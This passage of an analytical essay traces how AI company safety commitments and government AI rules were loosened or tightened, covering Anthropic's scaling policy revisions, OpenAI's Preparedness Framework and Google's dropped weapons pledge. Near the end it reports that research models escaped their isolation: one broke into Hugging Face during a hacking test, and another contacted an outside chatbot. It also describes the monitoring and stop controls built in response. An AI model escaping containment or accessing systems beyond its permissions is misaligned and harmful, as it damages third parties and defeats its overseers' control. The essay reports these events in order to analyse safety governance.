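OpenAI replaced a rule excluding military customers with one excluding a kind of harm. An outsider could easily tell whether an army was using ChatGPT, but would find it much harder to tell whether a system that helps an army plan its supplies contributes to harm. OpenAI said the change was for clarity, although the new rule needs more interpretation than the old one. Of the company cases, this is the closest to quiet erosion.

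In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on software to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In February 2025 it removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. The new principles commit it to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Two senior executives cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

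Reporters noticed the change the same day, and Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International criticised it. Google dropped the promise rather than claiming it had always allowed weapons, which makes this closer to repeal than to erosion, though the executives' post did not draw attention to the removal.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out what the company would do as its models became more dangerous. The first version, in September 2023, included a commitment to pause if safety measures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes this as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the same promise.

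Anthropic changed smaller parts of the policy in the meantime. In 2024 it reviewed the policy's first year and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the testing interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The same revision dropped a requirement to show a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next danger level, because nobody could calculate one reliably. It also turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive unaided into a "checkpoint", which triggered more testing instead of stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) judges on its policy updates page that its lapses posed minimal risk.

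Each reason is plausible, since hurried tests can miss dangers and an invented safety margin offers no protection. But in each case the company relaxed a requirement after finding it hard to meet. In May 2025, version 2.2 similarly dropped the requirement that the next level of security protect models against sophisticated insiders, such as an engineer with access to the company's systems. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees would add little to the risks this level addressed. Eight days later, it announced that it had reached the level.

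The largest change came in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest requirements into the second group. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says of these industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this had not yet happened.

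Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. It applies if the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. Neither condition holds in a close race with at least one careless rival. A pause would set Anthropic back most in such a race, which is also a case where the original promise would have mattered.

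Anthropic announced the rewrite openly, and outsiders disagreed about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, is more sympathetic. GovAI's researchers think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

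The new version also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, let outside experts review it. A trust meant to protect the company's public mission gained the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. These measures make it easier to see what the company is doing, but they do not oblige it to stop.

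### The threshold for automated AI research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which the US and British ban bills would also restrict as a precursor. The recent history of this threshold shows how hard it is to define one while approaching it.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0, published two weeks later, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April the company chose the first meaning. It is harder to satisfy because researchers who work twice as fast may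 still have to wait for computing power.

Anthropic described this on its website as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, though it wrote in the policy's change log that it had made "some substantive changes" to better reflect the original intent.

In July Anthropic also clarified that its threshold requires AI development to move twice as fast as it did before, not just twice as fast as it would without AI assistance. Suppose that compute and better methods normally make AI development nine times as effective each year. Then chips become scarce, and the yearly gain would fall to threefold without AI assistance, but AI assistance keeps it at ninefold. Two years at the slower rate would also produce a ninefold gain, so AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been. This does not cross the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. To cross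 it, development would have to become about 81 times as effective in a year, as much as in two normal years combined. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not AI that merely offsets a slowdown.

That is a reasonable thing to measure, but not the only one. If AI were already doing half the work, progress could accelerate sharply once the chip shortage ended, and the threshold would have given no warning.

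Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the July redefinition, which would surprise anyone who expected every redefinition to serve the company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company bases this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had concluded with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold alone. The July wording allowed both conclusions because it covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

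By then, crossing the threshold had milder consequences. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to show adequate safeguards or stop. Under version 3.4, the main automatic consequences are an outside review if the company withholds important parts of its risk report, and promises to delay that depend on competitors. This change in consequences mattered more than the definition of the threshold, which had attracted most of the detailed argument.

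### OpenAI's framework and the Astra models

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, after taking safeguards into account. The company would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing any that remained critical.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Under both versions of the framework, safeguards can make a dangerous model acceptable. The new version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Its conditions for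 doing so include announcing the change publicly and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved AI that can copy itself or act alone for long periods into a category for further research. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the company had dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had not listed this among the changes.

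Some of the new definitions are well protected against a shifting baseline. Biological risk counts as High if a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Self-improvement counts as Critical if AI lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. A fixed year prevents the company from comparing each model only with the last one. The weakness in ControlAI's clause on "material improvement" is that it allows this comparison.

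In August 2026 OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking. It paused training for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold and had set out the stronger safeguards needed for release. It has since released the model as GPT-6.2 Astra, which is now among the strongest on the market.

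This sequence fits the 2025 text, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. The clause did lead the company to slow down and add protections. But OpenAI decided when the model officially became Critical, how much of the work to pause and what the safeguards had to achieve, while it had a valuable product waiting. The delay lasted a few weeks, which is shorter than readers in 2025 might have expected from the phrase "halt further development".

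OpenAI is now replacing the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considers the framework, written largely in 2023, out of date for systems that can hack on their own. The people who apply the rules may have changed too. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded in July the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

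### Limits that became stricter

The clearest case of tightening is OpenAI's change to its safety rules after an accident in July 2026. During a hacking test, one of its research models escaped the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, even though this uses about 20 per cent more computing power.

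In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a wider set of rules for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the control system fails.

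The last detail is a good defence against erosion, because safety does not depend on someone remembering to act. However, the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. On 20 September another research model found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Under the new rules, the monitoring system automatically stops a training job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

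The strict isolation also ends when staff begin to use a model. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. If the company began to count more of its research as ordinary staff use, it could move work out of isolation without changing the rules for either stage. OpenAI itself conducts the review between stages that is meant to prevent this.

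In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Its further aspiration was full safety cases, which are structured arguments of the kind that aviation and nuclear companies use.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony that the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had twice formally asked the company to delay models. The group considers this limited evidence that the committee is trying to do its job.

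Anthropic has also gone beyond its written policy. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not apply to development. In the same month Amodei proposed laws that would limit the speed of AI progress and prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A company can therefore become stricter in practice after weakening its written promises, but the public can rely on that strictness only while the company chooses to continue it.

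### The changes by direction and route

The table sorts the main changes by how people made them. The last row covers open removal, while the other rows cover ways a rule can erode while it still appears to be in place.

| Route | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | OpenAI replaced "military and warfare" with a narrower rule on weapons and harm (2024). Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated AI research (April and July 2026) | EU legislators added sexual images made without consent to the Act's forbidden practices (2026) |
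| Threshold | The European Commission let companies add up to a third of a model's original compute before they become providers (2025). Anthropic doubled the interval between tests (2024) | The US Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange condition that the A800 and H800 had avoided (2023) |
| Exemption | The US government allowed licences for the H20 and H200 (2025 and 2026). OpenAI allowed itself to lower its requirements if a competitor did (2025) | The US government required licences for the H20 (April 2025, reversed within months) |
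| Delay | The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, and for regulated products by 12 (2026) | OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic paused general releases (2026) |
| Open removal or new duty | Trump revoked the 2023 order (2025). Google dropped its weapons pledge (2025). Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to stop (2026) | OpenAI required monitoring, offline training and reviews between stages (2026) |

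Counting the entries would not be very informative, because one company testing less often is not comparable to the export of thousands of chips. The table is also biased towards changes that somebody noticed, so it would omit a company that reinterpreted an internal rule without publishing anything.

In the known cases, critics usually noticed the changes within days but could not reverse them, because the people who made the changes did not need their agreement. This is evidence against the idea that defenders of a rule fail mainly because they miss small changes. The Commission's guidelines on modified models are a partial exception, because they were public but too technical to attract much attention.

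When governments and companies loosened a limit, they most often cited competition or the difficulty of complying. They tightened limits mostly after something had visibly gone wrong, such as the Hugging Face break-in or the sale of chips designed to avoid a rule. There would be few such incidents under a successful ban, so its defenders might have fewer occasions to tighten it. Waiting for an incident would also be unsafe if the first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

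A treaty would probably erode more slowly than company pledges have. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy in an afternoon, whereas raising the compute limit in the MIRI draft would require both the United States and China to agree. Anthropic also withdrew its promise mainly because its rivals had made no equally binding one. A ban that bound every developer would largely remove that reason, if developers believed it was being enforced. The chip controls are a better comparison because they were binding law, but the government that wrote them also loosened them in return for a share of the revenue.

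Laws have begun to limit companies' ability to change their promises without telling the public. California's 2025 law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices meet this law and the EU's code for general-purpose models. A developer in California can still weaken its framework, but it risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it ignores the published version.
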